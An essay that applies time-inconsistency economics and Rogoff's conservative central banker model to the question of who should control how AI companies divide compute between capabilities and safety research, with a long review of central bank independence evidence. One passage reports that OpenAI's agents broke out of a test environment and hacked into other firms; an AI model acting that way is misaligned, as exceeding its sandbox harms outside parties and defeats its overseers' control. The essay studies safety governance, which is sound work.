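# Giving an independent, safety-minded authority control over how AI companies divide research compute

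## Why a company may not keep a promise to shift AI research to safety

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, depend on compute, the computing power used to train AI models, run them for customers and experiment on them. Compute is scarce, so each company has to divide it between uses. Some goes to capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, for instance at writing software or finishing long tasks without help. Some also goes to safety research, which makes them more reliable, easier to control and better understood. The safety share is the fraction of a company's research compute and automated research labour that goes to safety research.

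Safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully, for example, also makes it a better product. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect most research to be a mixture, and in *How to pace the US frontier* they doubt that a regulator could separate the two, because the company will always know more about the work than the regulator.

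Some plans for making AI safe rely on raising the share of research devoted to safety later, during crunch time, the period when AI does much of AI research and systems approach dangerous capabilities. The division of research effort matters most then. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down is worth more late in the process than early, partly because haste is riskier by then and partly because the AI systems will be clever enough to help with the safety work. So a company might reasonably push ahead now and promise to put its machines to work on safety when the danger is near. But it would have to keep that promise when it has the most to lose by doing so.

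### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic published the fullest figures in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). By May 2026, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's share prospectus, put the figure at 90%.

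Code is only part of research, so a test on a whole project is more informative. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-based agents worked on an open safety question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, and scored researchers by how much of that gap they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using roughly $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

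It is harder to say whether any of this makes AI as a whole improve faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that the newest model quadrupled a person's output. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has warned that such surveys rarely yield well-calibrated answers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own benchmarks did show one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November METR calculated that Anthropic's internal figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier pace. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028; a simple METR model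 projects that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

For now, AI seems to carry out most of the research, while people make most of the choices about what to do. That already changes what a safety effort consists of. Anthropic observes that carrying out the work "now costs almost nothing in human time", though it still uses compute. In the supervision experiment, an hour of agent work cost about $22. A company cannot hire a thousand good safety researchers in a month, but it could start a thousand agents in an afternoon if it had enough free chips. Once agents do most research labour, the amount of safety research depends on how many chips are running it, and the number of people on the safety team is a poor guide. Every one of those chips could be running capabilities work instead.

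### Plans that stop being best

A plan can be best when announced but stop being best for the planner when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Suppose a teacher announces an exam for the last day of term so that the students will study. Once they have studied, holding the exam would only make them nervous and give the teacher a weekend of marking. The teacher's best choice that day is therefore to cancel it, even though the teacher has learned nothing new and cares about the same things as before. But students who expect this will not study in the first place.

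Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea central to economic policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it declares that it will not pay for dams. But once houses stand on the plain, building a dam is better than letting them flood. Builders know this, so they build the houses and the government pays for the dam.

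The example that mattered most to later economists was inflation. Suppose a government promises to keep inflation low, and firms and workers set prices and wages on that basis. The government then has a reason to break its promise, because unexpected inflation would reduce unemployment for a while. Firms and workers can foresee this, so they build higher inflation into prices and wages from the start, and the country gets higher inflation with no fall in unemployment. This happens even if everyone is sensible and honest, because the government has discretion, meaning it can make whatever choice is best at each step regardless of earlier promises. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow fixed rules, even though a rule will sometimes look wrong at the time.

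An AI company may break a promise to move compute to safety because much of the benefit of making the promise comes early. Researchers who worry about AI come to work there, lawmakers feel less need to step in, and the public extends some trust. By the time the company has to move the compute, it has already had most of these benefits, and keeping the promise means taking compute away from its other research. Breaking the promise would still hurt its reputation, but that may matter little to a company that expects the next year or two to decide who leads the industry.

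### OpenAI's 20%

The clearest case so far began on July 5, 2023, when OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the part of safety research that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend). They aimed to learn within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Their plan already assumed crunch time, since they intended to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then use "vast amounts of compute" to multiply its work. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

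OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over the following four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would shrink as a share of the company's total compute as the total grew. OpenAI could have kept the promise in full and still had a safety share far below 20% by 2027. The announcement also invited "excellent ML researchers and engineers" to apply, so OpenAI got some of the promise's benefit immediately.

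*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI never came close to delivering the compute it had pledged. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it got far less than the pledge through the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. One of these people said nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly all of the pledged compute in the fourth year.

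The team did publish some work, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, a problem Anthropic later gave to its agents. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike resigned days later and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it and moved its roughly 25 members to other work.

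Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike's posts support their account of a compute shortage, but not the exact amounts. The sources disagree about when the trouble began. Most said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. On that account, the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its compute. But one person told Kahn that the problems had been there from the start.

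If that person is right, the episode is not a clean example of time inconsistency, which requires that OpenAI wanted to keep the promise at first. It may have made a vague pledge that nobody inside was ever responsible for honouring. Either way, executives who had other uses for the chips kept control of the decision and reconsidered it every three months. This happened in 2023 and 2024, when AI did little of the research and an extra chip for capabilities achieved much less than it does now.

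### Why the temptation peaks at crunch time

While people do the research, extra compute helps only so much, because somebody has to think up the experiments and read the results. Automation eases that limit, since the same chips can run both the experiments and the AIs doing the research. The gains also compound, because better AI does better research.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a company's capabilities grow by 2% a month when all its research compute goes to capabilities, and that moving a fifth of the compute to safety cuts growth by a fifth, to 1.6%. After a year, the company is about 5% behind where it would have been. If automation raises full-speed growth to 10% a month, moving a fifth of the compute to safety cuts growth to 8%, and the company is about 20% behind after a year. Keeping the same promise then sets it back roughly four times as far. Returns to compute probably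 diminish, which would shrink both figures, but the company should still fall further behind when growth is faster.

Automation also reduces the effort that safety research takes, as the supervision experiment suggests. The two effects might cancel out for society, but they probably don't for the company, because it keeps the revenue and the lead over rivals, while much of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to everyone else. As a result, the company gives safety a smaller share of its research than the danger warrants, and this shortfall is likely to be largest when the danger is greatest.

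Anthropic's plans show that even a company that presents safety as its purpose can face strong pressure to keep compute on capabilities research. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads automated AI research as the core of the company's business plan. He also reports Anthropic's claim that the business will lose to rivals without it. A company that believes this will find it very hard to take compute away from automated capabilities research just as that research begins to produce results.

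It is also hard to tell when crunch time has come. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage from the filing and its amendments. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models because its current ones had not shown such a speedup. Anthropic deserves some credit for not waiting for firmer proof. But much of the evidence comes late, and Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts private, so outsiders cannot check its judgment. A company less willing to declare that it had met the threshold could put off a promise tied to crunch time for months without openly breaking it.

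Companies may not always give in to the temptation to break such a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI companies spend less on safety than is in their own interest, and would sell more if they spent more. Companies also sometimes pause their work. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into at least two other firms. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But that pause followed a public embarrassment, and a company that promised to shift compute before anything had gone wrong would have no such event pushing it to act.

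### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jan Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Still, only a small share of employees signed. One count that Mowshowitz quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the share at about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind lab.

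The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not call for a slowdown itself. They wanted the world to be able to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" because, they said, each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

Competition of this kind is a separate problem from time inconsistency. Even without rivals, a company could promise safety research, gain goodwill and then change course. Competition adds the fear of handing the lead to someone more reckless, which could affect even a company that badly wants to keep its word. At crunch time, both problems discourage a company from keeping its promise, since moving compute from capabilities to safety also slows its progress. IFP proposes a similar definition of pacing, in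 which the government should give companies incentives to move resources out of a risky kind of automated research and into safety work or useful applications once that research crosses a set threshold.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy, a fixed rule, looks fragile here. OpenAI's 20% was a sort of rule, but it had no agreed measure and nobody outside the company's management to enforce it. Even a well-drafted rule, written years ahead, might set a share that is badly wrong for the dangers that arise. In the 1980s the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested instead leaving monetary policy decisions open but giving them to someone who cares more about low inflation than society does. If an AI company has good reason to distrust the choice it will make at crunch time, should someone else decide how much of its compute goes to safety?

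## The conservative central banker model, step by step

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that society can gain by appointing what economists call a conservative central banker, even though the appointee will sometimes handle a crisis in a way society dislikes. The argument needs only two equations and some school algebra. The argument builds on a model that Barro and Gordon (1983) developed in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* to explain why inflation had been so high. Walsh's graduate textbook, *Monetary Theory and Policy* (2017), gives the full derivation.

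### Two equations

Workers and firms first agree on wages, based on the inflation they expect, πᵉ. Next, a shock, ε, hits the economy, such as a jump in oil prices (negative) or a good harvest (positive). These shocks average zero. The policymaker sees the shock and then chooses actual inflation, π. Real central banks control inflation indirectly and with some error, but including this in the model changes nothing important here.

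Output depends on how far inflation departs from what people expected:

y = b(π − πᵉ) + ε

Here y is the gap between output and its normal level. If prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed on wages, labour becomes cheaper for firms, so they hire and produce more. The number b measures how strongly output responds to this unexpected inflation. Inflation that everybody foresaw has no effect on output, because wages already allow for it.

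Society's loss, a score for how badly things are going, is

L = ½[λ(y − k)² + π²]

The ideal inflation rate is zero, and large misses do disproportionate harm because misses are squared. The number λ is the weight society puts on output relative to inflation, and k is how far above normal society would like output to be. Barro and Gordon explain that k is positive because income taxes and unemployment benefits tend to keep employment below its efficient level. If k were zero, the policymaker would have no reason to create surprise inflation, and the problem would disappear.

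### Why discretion produces inflation

Suppose the policymaker has exactly society's preferences and is free to choose inflation after wages are set and the shock has arrived. Is it worth raising inflation by a tiny amount h?

The inflation term in the loss goes from ½π² to ½(π + h)², an increase of πh plus ½h². Since h is tiny, h² is negligible. Output meanwhile rises by bh, which brings it closer to k and reduces the output term by λb(k − y)h. A little more inflation is therefore worth having whenever λb(k − y) is greater than π, and the policymaker stops where the two are equal:

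π = λb(k − y)

The public understands the policymaker's position, so its expectations are right on average and surprises average zero. Shocks also average zero, so y does too. Putting y = 0 into the stopping condition gives average inflation of λbk. Average output is the same as it would have been with no inflation.

To illustrate this inflation bias, let λ, b and k all equal 1 and leave out the shock. The policymaker's best choice is then π = (1 + πᵉ)/2. If the public expects zero inflation, the policymaker picks 0.5. If the public expects 0.5, the policymaker picks 0.75, and if it expects 0.75, the policymaker picks 0.875. The choice matches the public's expectation only when both equal 1.

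A promise of zero inflation fails because the policymaker can reduce the loss by breaking it. If the public believes the promise, the loss is 0.5 when the policymaker keeps it but only 0.25 when the policymaker breaks it, because output rises. But if the public anticipates this, it expects inflation of 1, actual inflation is 1, and the loss is 1.

Barro and Gordon argue that policymakers in this position "really are finding the optimal policy, subject to the applicable constraints". They compare advising policymakers to keep prices stable with advising a firm to produce more from the same inputs. A better-informed or better-intentioned policymaker would make the same choice, so the remedy has to change the constraints or the policymaker's preferences.

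Discretion does have one merit, which is how it handles shocks. Write p for surprise inflation, π − πᵉ. The average parts cancel, leaving p = −λby, and output is y = bp + ε. Substituting one into the other gives

p = −λbε/(1 + λb²) and y = ε/(1 + λb²)

With all three numbers equal to 1, a shock that would have cut output by 2 cuts it by only 1, because inflation rises by 1 and offsets the rest. Society wants this split, so the ideal arrangement would keep the response to shocks and remove only the average inflation, giving π = −λbε/(1 + λb²). Economists call this the commitment result, because a policymaker who could make a binding promise in advance would promise this rule.

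### Could reputation do the job?

A policymaker who breaks a promise this year may not be believed next year. Barro and Gordon consider a public that expects zero inflation until it sees any other rate, and then expects the full inflation bias in every later period. In the numerical case without shocks, breaking the promise gains the policymaker 0.25 once and loses 0.5 in every later period, so a policymaker who values each period more than a third as much as the one before will keep the promise.

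Reputation works less well if the game has a known end. In the last period the policymaker has no reputation left to protect, so everyone expects cheating. That removes the reason to behave in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Reputation can also stop working when the one-off gain from cheating suddenly grows. Barro and Gordon call reputation a "fragile approximation" to an enforced rule.

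### Changing the person

Barro and Gordon remark in a footnote that outcomes may improve if the policymaker's preferences differ from society's. Rogoff worked out how far they should differ. Let the agent's loss be

½[λ(y − k)² + (1 + δ)π²]

where δ is the extra weight on inflation. The agent still wants output at k and makes no promises. The stopping condition becomes (1 + δ)π = λb(k − y), since each bit of inflation now hurts the agent more. Following the same steps as before, average inflation is λbk/(1 + δ), and adding the response to shocks gives

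π = λbk/(1 + δ) − λbε/(1 + δ + λb²)

Output is y = (1 + δ)ε/(1 + δ + λb²).

The agent still has full discretion and still gives in to the temptation to inflate, but inflates less. The public knows this and expects less inflation, so wages rise more slowly from the start.

But the extra weight on inflation shrinks both parts of the formula. Average inflation falls, which is good for society. The response to shocks also falls, so more of each shock ends up in output than society would prefer.

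### How much extra weight is best?

This example again sets λ = b = k = 1 and gives the shock a variance of 1, so a typical shock moves output by about 1 if nobody responds. Society's expected loss has a fixed part of 0.50, because society wants more output than monetary policy can deliver on average. The rest comes from average inflation and shocks.

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total expected loss |
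|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion, society's own preferences (δ = 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Agent with δ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Agent with δ ≈ 2.2 (the best) | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Agent with δ = 5 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Infinite weight on inflation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Perfect commitment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The first small amount of extra weight reduces the loss from average inflation much more than it increases the loss from shocks. Raising δ from 0 to 0.1 cuts the loss from average inflation from 0.50 to 0.41, while the loss from shocks rises only from 0.2500 to 0.2506. The response to shocks is already the best possible at δ = 0, so a small change barely increases the loss, just as a small step from the bottom of a valley barely changes your height. Average inflation starts far from its best level, so the same change reduces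 its loss noticeably. Rogoff proves the general case with an envelope theorem, which formalizes this fact about small changes from an optimum.

At the other extreme, an agent with δ = 10 has already removed almost all the average inflation. Raising the weight from there to infinity reduces the loss from average inflation by about 0.004 but increases the loss from shocks by about 0.08. The best agent therefore puts what Rogoff calls a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

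Walsh gives the exact condition, where σ² is the variance of the shock:

δ = (k²/σ²) × [(1 + δ + λb²)/(1 + δ)]³

Since δ appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. In the numerical case, δ = 2.24 works because (4.24/3.24)³ is about 2.24. An agent with this δ closes roughly three quarters of the gap between discretion and perfect commitment.

Walsh raises the problem of identifying an appointee's preferences, and a government could not measure them precisely enough to be sure of choosing someone with a δ of 2.24. That precision hardly matters in this example, because any δ between 1 and 5 keeps the loss at about 0.9 or less. Choosing someone much too strict raises the loss far less than choosing someone who merely shares society's preferences.

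That depends on the size of the shocks. If their variance is 4 instead of 1, the best δ falls to about 0.9, and an agent with infinite weight gives a loss of 2.5, worse than the 2.0 under discretion. Such an agent behaves like a fixed rule of zero inflation, so the same figures apply to Kydland and Prescott's remedy. In this example a zero-inflation rule beats discretion only if the variance of shocks is below 2, while a conservative agent with the right δ beats it at any variance.

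In *Conservative central banks*, Hughes Hallett and Proske (2018) put measured volatility and projected output gaps into Rogoff's model. They found that the right central banker is almost twice as averse to inflation as society would have chosen. In countries with more volatile output, the banker should be less averse to inflation than that, but still more averse than society.

Another way to combine a rule with judgment is to limit discretion. Walsh describes work by Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe on a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public does not. Under certain conditions, it is best to cap inflation and let the bank choose freely below the cap. The cap should be lower when the bank is more tempted to inflate, and the bank should have no discretion if it knows little that the public doesn't.

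The public also has to know what sort of agent it has. In a related model by Cukierman and Liviatan, also in Walsh's book, the public is unsure whether the central banker can keep promises. Suppose the banker can, but the public gives this only a 70% chance. In one version, the banker's best choice at first is to announce and deliver 30% of the full inflation bias, because delivering zero inflation when the public expects some would cause a recession. An agent who is trustworthy but not yet trusted therefore gets worse results for a while, even with the right preferences.

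The model predicts that conservative central bankers lower inflation and make output more volatile. Walsh (2005) notes in *Central bank independence* that research has not supported the prediction about output.

### Changing the incentives instead

The table shows a gap between 0.87, the best the conservative agent can do, and 0.75. Two later proposals close this gap, at least in the simple model. Both use an agent who weighs inflation and output just as society does.

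Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed tying the central banker's rewards to the inflation that actually occurs. Suppose the banker receives a fixed sum and loses λbk for each unit of inflation. Inflation then costs the banker π + λbk at the margin, and the stopping condition becomes

π + λbk = λb(k − y)

The λbk terms on both sides cancel, leaving π = −λby. Average inflation is zero, and the response to shocks is the same as under discretion. In the numerical case, the penalty is 1 per unit of inflation and the expected loss is 0.75.

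A constant penalty on each point of inflation works because the temptation to inflate is the same size whatever the shock, so the penalty offsets it in every case. In Rogoff's version, the extra weight on inflation penalizes each additional point more heavily the higher inflation already is, so it also discourages inflation when a shock makes some inflation desirable. The government needs a fair idea of λ, b and k to set the constant penalty, but after that it only has to observe inflation and doesn't need to check what shock the banker saw.

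Few central bankers would accept a contract that docks their pay this way. Walsh calls the contract a "useful fiction" for working out which incentives an institution should create. The penalty could instead be a smaller budget for the bank, or dismissal of the governor if inflation passes a critical level. Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, suggest either a lower chance of reappointment or public criticism after an outside review.

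Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, got the same result by changing the banker's target. The banker's loss contains (π − π*)² instead of π², where π* is the assigned target. A banker with discretion overshoots the target by the usual bias, λbk, so average inflation is π* + λbk. Setting π* = −λbk brings the average to zero.

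This is the penalty contract in another form. Expanding ½(π + λbk)² gives ½π² + λbkπ plus a constant, and the middle term is the penalty. If society's ideal inflation rate were 2% and the bias 3%, the government would assign a target of −1% and the banker would overshoot it by three points on average. It would be odd to announce such a target. Svensson accepts that inflation may exceed these targets on average and that the public may not fully believe them, but he thinks targets are much easier to put into practice than contracts.

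So in the simple model, both the penalty contract and the lower target do better than the conservative banker. Walsh reports that Canzoneri, Nolan and Yates were suspicious of this result, arguing that if a simple penalty can remove the trade-off between credibility and flexibility, the model must leave out something important.

### When the temptation varies

Herrendorf and Lockwood (1997), in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, changed one assumption so that wage setters learn something about the shock before they sign contracts.

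Suppose the shock has two parts, s, which wage setters know about, and u, which they don't. In a year when s is bad, output will be low, so wage setters know the policymaker will be keener to inflate, and they allow for this in advance. Expected inflation is now λb(k − s), which varies from year to year with s. This variation doesn't affect output because nobody is surprised by it.

A constant penalty removes λbk and leaves −λbs. Average inflation is then zero, but inflation still varies, with no benefit. Giving the banker extra weight on inflation reduces this variation to −λbs/(1 + δ), so conservatism is useful again, even with a penalty in place.

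In the numerical case, suppose s and u each account for half of the shock's variance. The penalty alone gives an expected loss of about 1.13. Adding an extra weight of 2.24 (which again happens to be the best value) lowers it to 0.93. The best possible binding promise would give 0.88.

A penalty that changed with s would solve the problem without a conservative central banker. Herrendorf and Lockwood's argument for appointing one therefore depends on the government being unable to write a contract with that penalty. That assumption seems reasonable, since the strength of a future temptation is hard to define in advance and harder to prove afterwards.

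Other versions of the model reach similar conclusions. Svensson studied economies where unemployment persists, so this year's temptation to inflate depends partly on last year's unemployment. A fixed target then removes only the average bias, and reaching the commitment result requires both a target that varies with conditions and a conservative banker to pursue it. Persson and Tabellini considered contracts that cannot depend on the economy's normal level of output. If that level varies enough, the best contract also penalises the square of any miss from the target, which works much like extra weight on inflation. The penalty should be heavier when the temptation varies a lot, and lighter when the bank has large shocks to offset.

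The direction of the bias can also change. When interest rates are stuck at zero, a central bank may want the public to expect more inflation but be unable to convince people that it will come. Persson and Tabellini found that the ideal contract may then reward inflation instead of penalising it. Schmidt's *Conservatism and Liquidity Traps* found that a conservative banker can still help. In his model, the prospect of rates hitting zero pulls inflation below target even in normal times, and a banker who cares more about stabilising inflation lets it fall less.

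### Who stops the government from firing the banker?

All three remedies depend on the government leaving the arrangement alone once the public has relied on it. Walsh points out that once wages are set, the government has a reason to dismiss the conservative banker and appoint someone who shares its preferences.

The numerical case shows how strong that reason is. With the best conservative banker in office, the public expects inflation of 0.31. In a year without shocks, society's loss is 0.55 if the government keeps the banker. If it fires the banker after wages are set and chooses inflation itself, the loss falls to 0.43, a gain of 0.12. Under the penalty contract, the public expects zero inflation, and breaking the contract reduces the loss from 0.50 to 0.25, a gain of 0.25. The contract performs better than the conservative banker when everyone respects the arrangement, but the gain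 from breaking it is about twice as large.

Critics such as Bennett McCallum have argued that delegation only moves the problem, since a government that cannot commit to low inflation may be no better at committing to a banker or a contract. Walsh accepts that the problem moves but thinks moving it can help. Governments can change a policy quietly, whereas firing a central banker partway through a long term is public and may damage the government's reputation. In a 1992 model by Susanne Lohmann, the government can overrule its banker if it accepts a penalty, and it does better by keeping that power for extreme shocks.

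## What the record of central banks shows

Governments have given central banks very different degrees of independence, so economists can check whether countries with more independent banks had lower inflation. Most of this research measures independence by the laws on who appoints the governor and for how long, whether ministers can overrule an interest-rate decision, and whether the bank has to lend to the treasury. Rogoff's model concerns the banker's own preferences, which are slightly different from legal independence. An independent banker could in principle care very little about inflation. In practice, independence and a commitment to low inflation tend to go together, partly because many central bank laws name stable prices as the goal.

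### Early comparisons between countries

The best-known comparison, Alesina and Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), covers sixteen rich countries. It scored each central bank's independence from 1 to 4 by averaging two earlier indices of central bank law, and compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the highest scores, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the lowest. The low-inflation countries didn't seem to do worse in other ways, since Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control of the bank affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates.

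Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied a wider set of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They coded sixteen features of each central bank's law, such as the rules for dismissing the governor and the limits on lending to the government, and combined them into an index from 0 to 1. Industrial countries with more legally independent central banks tended to have lower inflation. Legal independence had no such association with inflation in developing countries, but those that replaced their central bank governors more often tended to have higher inflation.

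This is probably because the law in many poorer countries was a bad guide to who ran the bank. A legal term of eight years means little if governors last two. Turnover is also a flawed measure, because a government may sack a governor when inflation is already high.

The sixteen-country chart went into textbooks. Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence* captions it with the claim that more independent central banks "tend to produce lower rates of inflation". A scatterplot of sixteen countries can't establish that causal claim.

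### Why the pattern may not be causal

Adam Posen argued in 1993 that central bank independence and low inflation have a common political cause. Banks have good reason to oppose inflation, because it lets borrowers repay them in money that buys less. Where banks are politically strong, they can press for both an independent central bank and low inflation, so the two would appear together even if independence had no effect of its own. Posen built a measure of how effectively a country's financial sector could oppose inflation, using features such as the structure of its banking industry and the fragmentation of its party system. Once he controlled for this measure, independence no longer helped to predict inflation.

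If Posen is right, a country that copies Germany's central bank law without Germany's politics will gain little, because politicians will ignore or repeal the law when it becomes inconvenient.

Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer took up a similar worry in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (1994). They showed with a variant of Rogoff's model that a society that dislikes inflation more will choose a more conservative banker. Such a society would probably have had lower inflation anyway, so comparing countries exaggerates what the banker achieved. But the banker can still achieve something, because Rogoff's case for a conservative appointee holds in this model however much the society dislikes inflation.

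The common cause could also be the way a country sets wages. The political scientist Peter Hall credited Germany's low inflation at least as much to centralised wage bargaining as to its central bank, the Bundesbank. The metalworkers' union set the pattern for other industries. Debelle and Fischer report one test that went against this kind of explanation. Thomas Havrilesky and James Granato put measures of union power, left-wing government and public sector size into a regression alongside central bank independence, and none of these three helped explain inflation.

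Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, compared average inflation in 62 countries between 1973 and 1994. Legal independence made little difference once they controlled for a broader set of influences, including openness to trade, political instability, government debt and each country's earlier inflation. Openness mattered more, possibly because surprise inflation weakens the currency and makes imports more expensive, so an open economy gains less from it. Debt mattered too, and heavily indebted governments have a reason to want inflation because it reduces the real value of what they owe.

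These regressions may understate the effect of independence. In many of the countries sampled, the law described the bank's real position poorly, and measuring a cause badly tends to make its effect look smaller. Controlling for earlier inflation can also hide part of the effect. If an independent bank kept inflation low in the 1960s, and this made low inflation easier to maintain in the 1980s, the regression attributes the bank's contribution to earlier inflation.

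The studies that favour independence also have measurement problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a review for the US Congress, questions how researchers turn legal language into numbers. It also objects that the samples mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates. Until the early 1970s most rich countries tied their currencies to the dollar, which forced them to follow American monetary policy fairly closely regardless of their own laws. The review suggests that some of these studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation, which is roughly Posen's point.

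### Following countries through a reform

Attitudes to inflation and the strength of banking lobbies change slowly, whereas a central bank law changes on a known date. Comparing a country with itself before and after a reform therefore removes much of Posen's concern. Dozens of countries rewrote their laws in the 1990s, so later researchers had many more reforms to study.

*Central Bank Independence and Price Stability* (Sven-Olov Daunfeldt and Xavier de Luna, 2008) found that most of the 29 OECD countries it studied had already brought inflation down before they made their central banks more independent. This timing weakens the case that the independence laws caused the fall. Perhaps voters or governments turned against inflation first, and the laws followed. The laws could still have helped to keep inflation down afterwards.

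Politics also affects how well a reform works. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work*, argue that reform should have the most effect where political leaders face moderate constraints. Leaders who face few constraints can disregard the new law, and leaders who face strong ones were probably not running very bad policies before the reform. The inflation data fitted this account.

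In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) studied poorer countries again, using annual data on 118 of them from 1980 to 2013. Unlike Cukierman and his coauthors, they found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, and that the association was stronger in democracies.

This later work answers part of Posen's objection, because a lobby that was equally strong before and after a reform can't explain a change in inflation. But a lobby that grew stronger could have caused both the reform and the change. Inflation was also falling in most of the world during these years. The evidence is consistent with a real effect of delegation, probably smaller than the early charts suggested, and mostly in places where something already makes the government obey its own laws.

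### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

Debelle and Fischer distinguish two kinds of central bank independence. A bank has goal independence if it can set its own final aims, for example by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue its aims, which in practice mostly means setting interest rates.

New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence. Its governor signed an agreement with the government that specified the path of inflation, allowed for supply shocks, and let the governor decide how to meet the target. The US Federal Reserve had both goal and instrument independence to a large degree, because Congress had given it a vague mandate. A bank ordered to increase the money supply at a fixed rate would have neither.

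Debelle and Fischer ran regressions on 17 industrial countries to find out which features of central bank law mattered. Inflation was about 4.3 percentage points lower in countries where the law made monetary stability a goal of the central bank, with a standard error of 1.3. This difference fell to about 2.3 points when the regression also included the bank's economic freedoms (setting its own lending rate, refusing to finance the government). Each additional economic freedom was associated with inflation about one point lower. Rules about appointments and the bank's relations with ministers had no clear effect of their own.

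Debelle and Fischer conclude that a central bank should have a clear goal set from outside and freedom to choose how to meet it. Their data support this only weakly. Their regression covers 17 countries, and when it includes both variables, neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When they replaced their yes-or-no measure of the bank's legal goal with a more detailed one, the relationship with inflation disappeared.

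They also warn that a central bank can be too independent, as Rogoff's model had implied. Their practical evidence is a comparison of Germany and the United States. From 1960 to 1992 the two economies grew at the same average rate. German inflation was lower, at roughly 3.4% a year against 4.8%, but the variance of German growth was about 60% higher.

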